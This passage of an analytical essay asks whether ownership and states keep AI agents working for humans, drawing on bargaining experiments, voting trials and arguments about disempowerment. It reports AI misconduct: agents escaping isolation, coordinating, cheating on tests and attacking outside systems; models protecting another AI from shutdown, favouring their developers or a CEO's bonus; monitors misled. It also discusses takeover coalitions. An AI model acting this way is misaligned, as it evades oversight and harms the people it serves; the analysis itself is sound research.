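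Two further treatments could tell these explanations apart. In the first, participants would learn that their opponent's earnings go to a stranger, while their own pay never depends on an AI. In the second, their pay would depend on an AI agent elsewhere, and their opponent's earnings would go to nobody. If refusals fell only in the second, a personal stake would be the more likely cause.

The offers don't settle the question. Concern for whoever received the AI's earnings should have raised the average offer towards the 41.7 points that people gave to human opponents, but it stayed at 38.3. With so few participants, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 3.5, nearly the whole gap between offers to human and AI opponents. Fu and colleagues suggest that the advantage of moving first in this game outweighed any generosity. Proposers may also have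 been learning what GPT-5.4 would accept. When Fu and colleagues separately tested each possible offer 100 times on the model, it accepted 38 points 98% of the time and 30 points only 62% of the time.

### Other games with machines

In an online experiment, people were much more generous to a machine when it had a human behind it (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*). Of the 1,198 participants, 899 made decisions, each choosing 30 times between a division that favoured themselves and one that was better for their partner. Some played a game in which they simply chose, and others played one in which their partner first decided whether to leave the choice to them. Neither game included an unfair offer that participants could refuse.

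| Who received the partner's earnings | How often participants shared |
|---|---|
| A human partner | 29.9% |
| Another participant, with a machine as partner | 24.3% |
| The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Participants were not told | 14.5% |
| The machine | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 9.4% |

Participants who were ahead of their partner would give up about 53 pence to raise a human partner's earnings by £1. They would give up about 31 pence if the partner was a machine whose earnings went to a human, and close to nothing if no human received them. They shared almost as readily when that human was the machine's programmer as when it was an uninvolved participant. The programmer is the closest equivalent to an owner in these experiments, but was one of the experimenters and kept the money for research. People might share less readily with a shareholder in a trillion-dollar company.

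A human beneficiary substantially raised giving in von Schenk and colleagues' study but had no visible effect on offers in Osaka. The difference in sample size may explain part of this. Von Schenk's participants were also told plainly where the money went, and they could give without guessing what the machine would accept.

An earlier study, *Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024), used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. People generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when a human benefited from the algorithm's earnings. This agrees with the general idea that it matters who benefits, but fits less well with the lower offers that Fu and colleagues' participants made to the AI.

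In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025), people played 21 rounds against an AI or a human. They refused offers that left them worse off more often when the offers came from an AI, and such offers from an AI upset them more. In the Osaka study, people refused human and AI offers at almost identical rates overall and reported less anger at the AI, and in the last five rounds they refused unfair offers from humans more often. The games differed in many ways, including the penalty for delay, so there may be no general answer to whether people resent unfair offers from an AI more than those from a person.

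*For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das, Meub and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 480 participants in which the player receiving the offer could choose what kind of opponent to face. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, many preferred a human to an autonomous AI even when this cost them money. A non-owner who thought only of income would never refuse alone and at a loss, as these participants did.

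### Choosing a side

Unlike these games, the one in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) let people choose allies. Any two of the three players could agree on how to divide 12 points and leave the third with nothing. The 2,234 participants played ten rounds with the same partners. All of them were human, but the screen labelled some as AI, and nobody knew their own label.

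In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human. The gap did not shrink noticeably over the ten rounds. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind and struck a deal with only one of them, they chose the one labelled human 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This is some evidence that people tend to favor other people when they can form a coalition, but they didn't often exclude the AI. More than half of all agreements, across all groups, included all three players. Godazgar and colleagues attribute about 71% of the earnings gap to worse terms for players who were included, and only 29% to exclusion.

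Some participants read that the AI players were autonomous agents, and others read that a person might have delegated decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.160 in the first group and £0.148 in the second. The test for ruling out a modest effect of the description narrowly failed, so a small effect remains possible, but the gap clearly persisted when participants knew a person might be behind the AI.

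This finding on offers agrees with the Osaka experiment, where people also gave the AI less whether or not its earnings could reach a participant. The two studies differ more on the effect a human beneficiary can have. Participants in Osaka had reason to think of fellow students whose payment rule was assigned by chance, while a player who hands a negotiation to a machine has chosen to, and others may hold that against them.

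An owner who sends an agent to bargain could therefore get worse terms than one who sends a person. Non-owners would gain a little from this without having to organize. The owner could avoid the worse terms by not revealing that the negotiator is an AI, where the law allows that.

### Shares and votes

A stake might also change which rules people vote for. Jha and Shayo tested this in *Valuing Peace* (2019) with a randomized trial before the 2015 Israeli election. They gave likely voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and an incentive to trade them actively for up to seven weeks, without any political messages. They report that the assets shifted votes towards parties more supportive of the peace process.

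Jha and Shayo reject the explanation that people voted to protect their investments. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, let alone move a share price, so a small investor has almost no financial reason to vote differently. They found instead that the treatment reduced opposition to concessions for peace and made people more aware of the economic risks of conflict. An earlier version of *Valuing Peace* adds that the initial amounts and the dates when people had to sell were also random, so one can compare voters with larger and smaller holdings.

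Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo ran a related trial in England, published in 2021 as *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*. Participants from a national sample received money to invest over six weeks. Those who invested in stocks moved to the right on policy and on questions about personal responsibility, equality and whether people deserve what they earn. Margalit and Shayo attribute the change mainly to greater familiarity with markets and less distrust of them.

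In both countries, people who traded shares came to think more like investors. This moved voters to the right in England but to the left in Israel, because Israeli parties divide largely over the conflict and peace is usually good for business.

Thinking like an investor could make people either more or less willing to limit AI agents. A new shareholder might start to worry about accidents that could damage the whole economy, and so support limits. Or the shareholder might come to trust AI firms more and see regulation as the main threat. The Israeli trial makes the first reaction plausible and the English trial the second. The effect of giving the public shares in AI firms would depend on which reaction is stronger. Active trading may also matter. Most people with a stake in AI firms hold it through a pension or index fund they rarely look at, so they get much less of the weekly exposure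 that both trials provided.

### From small stakes to large ones

The sums in these experiments were tiny. In Osaka, a point was worth 40 yen and only one round in ten counted, so giving up 40 points cost 1,600 yen if that round counted and 160 yen on average, or roughly a dollar. By contrast, the owner in the worked example could lose most of its income by joining a refusal, and Anthropic's founders each have billions of dollars at stake. People who give up a dollar out of sympathy or spite may not give up far larger sums for the same reasons.

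The participants also lacked most of what makes an owner important. They could not instruct the agent they faced, sell it or switch it off, and none of them received its earnings. A closer test would have three players, an AI and two humans. One human would receive a share of the AI's earnings and could either back the AI or join the other human in a costly refusal. The experimenter could then raise that share from 5% to 50% and see when that person began to side with the AI.

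For now, the bargaining experiments are better evidence about non-owners than about owners. They suggest that people will often give a machine less than they would give a person, and that knowing who gets the machine's money can narrow this gap, though not reliably. The voting trials are mainly evidence about small savers. Jha and Shayo ruled out a direct financial motive for their voters, but a founder or large investor has one, because a single large donor can hope to change a law that affects the value of their own shares.

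Von Schenk and colleagues did not tell some participants where the machine's earnings went, and asked them to guess. About 42% thought that nobody received the money, which is the most convenient belief for someone who has just kept most of it. Of 150 other people who read the same instructions but didn't play, only 18% thought so. The two groups took part in separate studies, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that people lean towards beliefs that excuse choices that earn them money, even when the sums are small. The result may apply more strongly to large owners, who have more money at stake.

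An owner of AI agents has far more money depending on a belief that is just as hard to check. In the worked example, a single owner stops its agent if it puts the chance of losing control above 6.8%. With nothing to gain, the owner would have put that chance at 8%. If it persuades itself that the chance is 5%, it will keep the agent running and sincerely believe that this is safe.

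## Does ownership keep AI agents working for humans?

An owner has a strong reason to notice when an agent costs it money, though having money at stake may also lead it to ignore a small chance of disaster. Suppose the agent in the worked example secretly diverts 2 units of output to its own aim. With *t* at 9, the owner O and the agent then make 7 alone and 10 with the non-owners H. O's income falls from 10.5 to (7 + 10)/2 = 8.5, while H still gets (10 − 7)/2 = 1.5. O bears the whole loss, so it would pay up to 2 to find and stop the diversion.

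O also has better tools for this than an employer has with a person. O can read the agent's records, retrain it, give its computers to a different model or switch it off, and the agent has no savings or legal rights to fall back on. A business that only rents an agent can't retrain it, but it can switch to another developer. Developers that want to keep these customers have to build agents that do what customers ask.

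### Paying for harm

Owners have less reason to prevent harm that falls on other people. Suppose an agent finds a shortcut that earns its owner an extra 1 and costs others 3. The owner will allow the shortcut unless they expect to pay for the harm. If a court could make them cover the full 3, they will forbid the shortcut only if they think the chance of such a ruling is above one in three.

The law can't shift this burden onto the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares AI agents with people who act for a client, such as someone sent to buy goods. A human agent who spends $150 when the client authorised $100 may owe the extra $50, and can face criminal penalties for worse conduct. Software has no money to lose and can't be deterred by prison, so liability has to fall on a person or a firm. Riedl and Desai consider it unsettled how far liability extends to the companies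 that train or deploy an agent, though they think courts may hold developers responsible in some cases.

Liability works less well for the worst harms. In the refusal example, O and H each lose 100 if control is lost, and O keeps its agent running as long as it puts the chance of that below 6.8%. If O also had to compensate H in full, this threshold would fall to 3.6%. But if O could raise only 20 to pay H, the threshold would be 5.7%, and after a real loss of control there might be no court to make O pay even that. Compulsory insurance, paid for in advance, would bring the threshold closer to 3.6%.

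### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, has made a broader case that ownership keeps the gains with humans. His notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, answer a paper which argued that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government little by little, without any AI seizing power. He accepts that AI may end wages for human work. He doesn't accept that humans as a group would then lose their income, and considers three cases:

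- **AI agents earn no wages.** All income is then a return on capital, and humans own the capital.
- **They earn wages, but anyone can make more of them.** Competition among copies pushes their wages down to what it costs to run them, so human income from capital is still much larger.
- **Their wages stay high.** Governments can tax more than half of the money and give it to people.

Owners wouldn't have to understand the new economy either, because they could have AI systems invest for them.

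The worked example gives the same result when *t* reaches 12 and O can do without other people entirely. O gets 12 and H gets nothing, so humans as a whole keep everything, but most of them have no share. Davidson likewise expects only a small fraction of humans to own the assets, and accepts that governments may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. He distinguishes this concentration of power among humans from humans losing power altogether.

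Davidson also doubts that the people at the top would let humanity lose power. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the states that matter most, and if alignment were solved, truthful AI advisers would warn them of what was coming. These leaders would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than in a single prisoner's dilemma. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

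The conduct of AI firms so far makes the step about cooperation less convincing. Only a few companies lead the field, yet Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it didn't expect the others to pause too. Davidson could reply that these companies don't yet have advisers they can trust, and that none of them faces certain ruin. His argument then depends heavily on the assumption that alignment is solved, and he writes in his notes that his conclusion changes without it.

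Davidson also makes the best case he can against his own view, and finds it stronger than he expected. He imagines about twenty leading developers in several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models. The agents don't seek power, but they sometimes pursue worthless aims of their own. Owners who tolerate this get ahead of owners who don't. The tolerant owners come to believe that the agents' aims are as good as anyone's, and they prefer AI systems that play down the danger. Each of them gains relative to other humans while humanity's total share shrinks. This conflict is like the one among the ten owners who would all prefer a general halt.

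His main doubt about this story is whether agents could stay slightly misaligned for long. Developers would put millions of AI systems to work on alignment for years. If those systems were aligned enough to help, they would fix much of the problem, and if they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

### Rival owners and opposed tasks

Ownership may also keep AI agents from uniting against humans, because competing firms give their agents conflicting tasks. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes products that already bargain for one party against another, including one that disputes consumers' bills by phone. It also gives the example of a company's purchasing agent negotiating with a supplier. A purchasing agent tasked with getting a lower price has a reason to expose cheating by the supplier's agent.

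In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that collusion tends to get harder as the parties' knowledge and roles become more diverse and more adversarial. Adding parties can also make it harder, but only if they differ from one another. Suppose twenty agents plot against their owners, and each has a 5% chance of giving the plot away. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If all twenty are copies of one model and respond in the same way, the chance remains 5%.

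Having many owners doesn't guarantee that kind of variety. Two rival insurers may rent the same model, such as Claude, and give it opposite instructions. The number of different models matters more than the number of firms using them, and a few developers make most of the models that businesses rent.

Even AI agents that run on different models might unite against humans. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* accepts that AI systems with different goals would have no loyalty to one another, but argues that they could negotiate much faster and more precisely with each other than with humans. The essay imagines a member of a small tribe who offers to help one colonial power against its rival. Either power would gain from the tribe's help, but the two powers meet far more often than either meets the tribe. The rival therefore hears of the offer and makes the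 first power a better one, and the tribe ends up with nothing. Highly capable AI systems might go further, for example by inspecting each other's code and jointly building a successor that serves a mixture of their goals.

Readers objected that colonial powers mostly fought one another, and that how well the peoples caught between them fared depended partly on whom they sided with. One reader also expected AI systems that share some human goals to form a coalition with humans, much as democracies allied in the Second World War. These objections weaken the historical example but not the point about communication. That point explains how AI systems could reach a deal quickly, but not why they would keep it.

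Humans also need to win over only one member of an alliance. Suppose ten agents have a 50% chance of seizing 100 units and would share them equally, so each expects 5. If an owner offers 6 for exposing the plan, any of the ten does better by accepting. The plotters can't match that offer for everybody, because it would take 60 units and they expect only 50 in total. But the agent has to believe the offer, and under present law the owner could take the reward back. So although ownership sets agents against each other, it also removes the simplest way of paying one to inform on the rest. An owner could instead train its agent to inform without payment, but this depends on the training being effective.

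One experiment suggests that AI systems may help each other without any deal. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes how researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. All seven took some step to protect the other AI, though nobody told them to or rewarded them for it. The researchers do not claim that the models felt loyalty. Protecting another AI in a test is also very different from joining it against an owner, which would require a shared plan and some way to divide the gains. Still, the result counts against assuming that agents from rival firms will be hostile to each other by default.

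### Which humans an agent serves

An AI agent can obey its owner while working against the person using it. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who asks an agent to find an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The shopper gets what they asked for and may never learn of the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach a legal duty of loyalty.

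Whom an agent works for depends partly on its design. According to Riedl and Desai, OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines required its models to put a platform's instructions first, then those of developers who build on it, and then the user's. Some ranking like this is probably unavoidable, because a bank, for example, can't let customers overrule its fraud checks. But it means the agent works for whoever deployed it when interests conflict.

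Some models also seem to favour the company that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts. They measured how much more favourably each company's models treated its own scandals than other companies'. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI showed a clear bias, while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google did not. The estimate for xAI was 0.15, on a scale where 1 means entirely favourable about its own company and entirely unfavourable about the rest.

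That is a modest bias, and Finke and Casper leave open whether any company intended it. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should not privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help users. If the company meant that, its models are serving its interests against its stated wishes. The lack of measured bias at the three companies suggests that a developer can avoid the problem.

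A developer's income can influence its models in less visible ways. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) considers a developer that earns more when people use its AI for longer, and that also controls the AI's training, personality and memory. The paper calls this a conflict of interest even if no user comes to harm. Over time, the AI could lead its users to want things it can easily supply, though each reply might look helpful. The paper recommends independent reviews of how developers train and evaluate their models.

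An agent can also fail its user without helping its owner. In a test described in *Loyal Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 negotiated a rental for a user and disclosed the user's budget to the other side. Suppose a tenant would pay up to $2,000 a month and the landlord would accept $1,600. If they split the $400 difference equally, the rent is $1,800. A landlord who knows the tenant's limit can hold out for nearly $2,000, which could cost the tenant almost $200 more a month. Non-owners who rely on agents to bargain for them might therefore do worse than the worked example predicts, even if nobody meant to exploit them.

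### The landed aristocracy

All this assumes that owners keep what they own. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that they would in a fast-growing economy. Like Barnett, he compares humans with the European aristocracy, but he asks why its wealth didn't protect its power. Aristocrats owned most of the land, then the main form of capital, and dominated politics, so they seemed well placed to own the industrial economy too.

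Millidge's main explanation is that capital changed form. Wealth had meant farmland, which gave steady, predictable returns. It came to mean factories, mines and railways, which were riskier but could grow much faster. Landowners could in theory have sold their estates and bought a share of everything new, but nobody knew which ventures would succeed, and many of the best funded their growth from their own profits and needed little outside money.

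Index funds have a similar weakness because they mostly hold companies that are already large. Most of Anthropic's growth in value so far came before an index fund could buy its stock, although savers shared in a little of that growth through Amazon and Alphabet. Savers who try to reach young companies through a pension fund that invests in venture capital pay intermediaries at every step and have almost no say over the result.

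Owners also lose value when they don't know what their property is worth to someone else. A landlord could charge a farmer nearly everything a field produced beyond what the farmer needed to live on, because both of them knew its yield. Suppose the field was worth £110 a year to a farmer and £500 to a factory owner. If the landlord knew only about farming and asked for £100, the factory owner would keep the other £400. Millidge expects AI agents to gain at humans' expense in the same way, because the agents will understand the new industries better than humans do.

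Small losses add up if whoever gains the lost share can reinvest it. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, they still have half of everything after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the real loss is much larger, because incumbents probably receive less than half of the new value an economy creates. The table below uses invented numbers to show an intermediate case. If owners leave their agents unsupervised, total capital doubles each round, but a fifth of it goes to the agents' own goals. If owners supervise their agents, they lose nothing, and their capital grows by half each round.

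| Rounds | Wealth of owners who supervise | Wealth of owners who don't | Share of the total that unsupervising owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 51% |
| 10 | 58 | 110 | 11% |

Each owner does better without supervision, so competition pushes all of them to give it up. After ten rounds, agents direct 89% of the capital, but the owners are 110 times as rich as when they started. Millidge accepts that humans could live very well while their share shrinks, as many aristocrats' descendants do today. The lost share matters most if humans and agents later disagree, because an agent that directs most of the capital has much more to bargain with.

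Many heirs of the aristocracy are still rich, and some have drawn the opposite lesson from this, but revolutions and land reforms ruined other families, for example in France and Russia. A fair test would follow every landed family from 1750 onwards, not just those whose names people still know. It would also need to separate wealth from political control, since Britain's dukes kept many of their estates after they lost control of Parliament.

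A bigger problem with the comparison, which follows from Davidson's argument, is that the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were people, while AI agents can't legally own anything. Whatever today's shareholders fail to capture therefore goes to founders, managers and other investors, and humans still own 100%. For agents to take the industrialists' place, the law would have to let them own property, or they would have to control property that humans own only on paper. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to give agents property rights, because a person can compete just as well by telling an agent to make as much money as possible and never checking on it. But that person relies entirely on the agent's alignment and has largely handed it control of the property.

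### Shares, managers and goals

Formal ownership can outlast control by centuries. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the King no longer decides what it collects or how the government spends the money. But English kings lost that control only after Parliament had fought a civil war against one and driven out another. People with legal power may be able to keep it until someone can force them to give it up.

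Most owners of AI companies have never had a say in what the models try to do, because buying a share doesn't give them one. A developer's staff write the model's guidelines and decide how to train it, under managers whom the board appoints. At Anthropic, eleven founders and trustees could choose the whole board. Anyone who expects an AI company to serve its shareholders is relying on these people to make that the model's goal. Shareholders who dislike the result can sell, but the buyer then has the same problem.

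Managers have always been able to put their own interests first, and AI agents might help them do it. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models from different developers whether a fictional company should cut spending that would pay off later. In each of many separate trials per model, they told the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the trials, the company was on course to miss that target by $30,000, and a cut could close the gap.

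When the bonus was at risk, models recommended cutting an additional 8.1 percentage points of the budget if they reported to the chief executive and 4.3 points if they reported to the auditor. The bonus made no detectable difference when the spending had no effect on operating income. In a follow-up, the increase was much larger when the bonus went to the model's own boss than when it went to another executive.

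The extra effect of reporting to the chief executive is small, at 3.8 points, and a result at least that large would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time, or 2.7% when the comparison is with the board and auditor trials together. The models were also fairly old by late 2026, and three of the eight showed no significant response to the bonus even when they reported to the chief executive. In So and Imas's tests, a plain instruction that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the advice worked best, cutting the response to the bonus in four models from 9.7 points to 1.9. Shareholders would have to rely on someone inside the company to write that instruction, and the chief executive has little reason to do so.

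### Agents that disobeyed their developers

Founders and managers have much more control than shareholders, but in 2026 agents acted against even their wishes. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems. The agents escaped the restrictions meant to isolate them, entered parts of OpenAI's own research network and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the events a warning shot and says agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

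The company had meant most of these agents to work separately, but they found ways to communicate, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a collective. Most were trying to cheat on the test, but some stopped working on their own task and looked for things that would help the group. One agent hesitated because it doubted it had permission, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the rest.

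For a time, then, some agents took direction from each other instead of their owner, as a coalition of agents would require. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second OpenAI model and the rest mainly to one internal model, so the coalition consisted mostly of copies. The incident supports the view that copies of a model can act as one party, though the agents that refused show that copies don't always behave alike. It is weak evidence about agents with rival owners, because OpenAI owned all of them.

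The incidents at Anthropic were different. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it judged that the models had been reckless and had tended to misread evidence that the systems were real. Each case involved a single model working on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no coordination, wider goals or attempts to hide anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online.

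Judged by whose goals it served, Claude was still mostly a tool in these cases, though a dangerous one. It pursued the task its developer had set but ignored limits the developer would have wanted it to respect. OpenAI's agents came closer to being a separate party. But they were trying, unsuccessfully, to get a better test score, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they sought income or lasting control.

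Both companies were slow to notice. An OpenAI team saw early signs in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what those signs meant. A security alert prompted the full investigation on 19 July. One of Anthropic's four cases dates from January 2026, but the company found it only in August. Anthropic also reports that one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the worst case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An agent that deliberately hid what it could do, like the AI in Mohseni's model, would presumably be even harder to catch.

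Once OpenAI understood what had happened, its legal and physical control worked. It stopped the tests, locked away the internal model and paused part of its training. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, at what the company calls significant cost. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to act, since the agents had attacked its network as well as someone else's. It gained a legal reason in November, when California sued it, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

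Both incidents took place without the safeguards that the companies put on their public products. In one test, OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its systems when it used ChatGPT's instructions and software. So an owner can make its agents much safer when it has customers to protect, but may take less care with agents it runs only for itself. In a simulation based on the incidents, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls the lower rate concerning too, though it isn't sure how well the simulation predicts real-world behavior.

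## Do states that own or depend on AI side with their citizens?

Governments can impose limits on AI agents that owners would not choose. A state can tax an AI firm, forbid it to release a model, seize its computers and send armed police to a data centre. It also claims to act for all its residents, including those with no stake in AI agents. In the worked example, a government that could stop the owner O and its agent from producing without the non-owners H would raise H's income from 1.5 to 6 at *t* = 9.

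Governments have their own interests in AI. Some own part of the industry, most could tax it, and a few see it as the basis of their future military power.

### What a state needs from its people

Elections give governments one reason to look after citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper Davidson's notes respond to, that governments' less visible dependence on people may matter more. States have needed people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices, which pushed them to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs security forces, whose members can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken all these ties by earning the money that the state taxes, watching the population, and helping to write and interpret the law.

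Suppose the state in the worked example takes 30% of all income. Total output is always 12, so the state always collects 3.6, but its dependence on H changes.

| | *t* = 0 | *t* = 9 | *t* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax that H pays | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Tax the state loses if H stops work | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tax the state loses if O stops work | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

As *t* rises, the state has less to fear from angry workers and just as much to fear from an angry owner.

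In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect governments that live on AI profits to spend less on people. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people either because those people bring in money or because they could threaten the organisation's hold on power. Such a state would get little return from schools or help for the unemployed. It might also hesitate to tax AI firms heavily to pay for a basic income, for fear of falling behind other states.

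Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil brings in about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The United States still depends on its people by this measure. In the 2025 fiscal year, the federal government got about half of its revenue from individual income taxes and a third from payroll taxes, but less than a tenth from corporate taxes. Citizens' loss of leverage as taxpayers is therefore a forecast, so it can't explain what the US government has done so far.

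A state could also side with H without stopping the agent. At *t* = 9, H keeps 1.05 after tax if O runs the agent, compared with 2.1 if O and H both refuse to use it. The state could pay H the missing 1.05 out of its 3.6 and still have 2.55, which is more than the 1.8 it would collect under a refusal. The state can therefore afford to compensate H, but it might not do so unless something makes it.

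### Oil states

Both works compare a future AI economy with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether such income harms democracy, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, and this held outside the Middle East too. Ross found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for representation, that oil money pays for repression, and that countries grow rich from oil without the changes in education and work that often come before democracy.

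But countries with oil differ from others in many ways, and some may have been undemocratic even without it. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century. They found that growing reliance on oil or minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Before that, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

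If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters whether the money goes to the state or to private firms. American AI profits go first to private firms, and the government gets only what it collects in tax. A state that owned the firms, or taxed them very heavily, would be more like an oil state. This is a problem for proposals that the state collect AI income on behalf of non-owners, because that income could make the state less dependent on them.

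Oil money has also led to very different results in different dictatorships. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, child deaths fell from 263 to 109.

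Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising paid for welfare, while those who felt safe kept the money. So citizens can still have leverage even when the state doesn't need their work. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would survive AI, because a government with automated surveillance and drones could stop most uprisings early. Oil states have never had that option, so their history may lead us to underestimate the danger.

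Norway is the usual counterexample. It put its oil money into a national fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But it had been a stable democracy since 1905, decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. Existing democracies may therefore have a good chance of staying democratic if they receive large incomes from AI.

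Norway's oil did not replace its workers, though. About 70% of the state's revenue comes from other sources, and Norwegians can still strike. Its experience is good evidence that a democracy can manage a large windfall, but weak evidence about a democracy in which most people's work has lost its value.

### Investor, customer and regulator

A state can have a conflict of interest even if it doesn't depend on AI income. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reports that in June 2026 President Trump argued for government stakes in AI companies, saying that the stakes would make Americans rich and that people would like AI better if they shared in its success. Sam Altman similarly suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to US sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI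 Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that owning a stake would conflict with the government's role as regulator.

That conflict had already arisen in practice, because the government was deciding when OpenAI could sell a product while reportedly discussing whether to own 5% of the company. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone, but the government asked it to begin with a small group of partners. On 8 July, six days after the reports of the 5% proposal, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards this as the point when government approval became standard practice.

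There is no public evidence that the talks affected the approval. A 5% stake at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would be worth about $43 billion, less than 1% of a year's federal revenue, so the money alone was a weak incentive. The larger problem was that outsiders could not check whether the talks had mattered. In June a bipartisan group in the House asked the Commerce Department for the criteria behind its export controls on two Anthropic models (Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August five Democratic senators called the administration's oversight unpredictable and its standards opaque (Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

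Ownership could also make a government more careful. If an agent causes a disaster, a private owner bears only part of the damage, but the state has to deal with all of it. A government that took all of that damage into account would be stricter than O, whether or not it owned shares. But officials may focus on the share price, which they can see every day, and discount a disaster that may never happen.

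As a customer, the US government has wanted fewer limits on AI. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its model Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that it should be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, and it had a point that a company nobody elected shouldn't set military policy. Anthropic's lawyers argued in court that the designation came from a social media post and was not a reasoned decision. On surveillance, though, the state punished the model's owner for wanting a limit that protected citizens.

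The Chinese state invests in, buys from and regulates Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops models and agents. In March 2025 Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) from investors including a fund owned by the city of Hangzhou, and state-owned investors in Zhuhai and Chengdu soon added more. Zhipu sells to public bodies and state-owned companies. It also needs clearance from the national internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public, under rules that require such services to uphold "core socialist values".

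Hangzhou gains if Zhipu wins contracts, including contracts with other parts of the state. The regulator is a separate national body, which reduces the conflict somewhat, but residents who object cannot vote out the city government or the regulator. The Chinese state has sometimes restrained its technology firms at great cost, as when it stopped the financial company Ant from selling shares in 2020. States therefore don't always put money first when dealing with owners, but a state that restrains owners to protect its own authority may still do little for its citizens.

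### Rivalry between states

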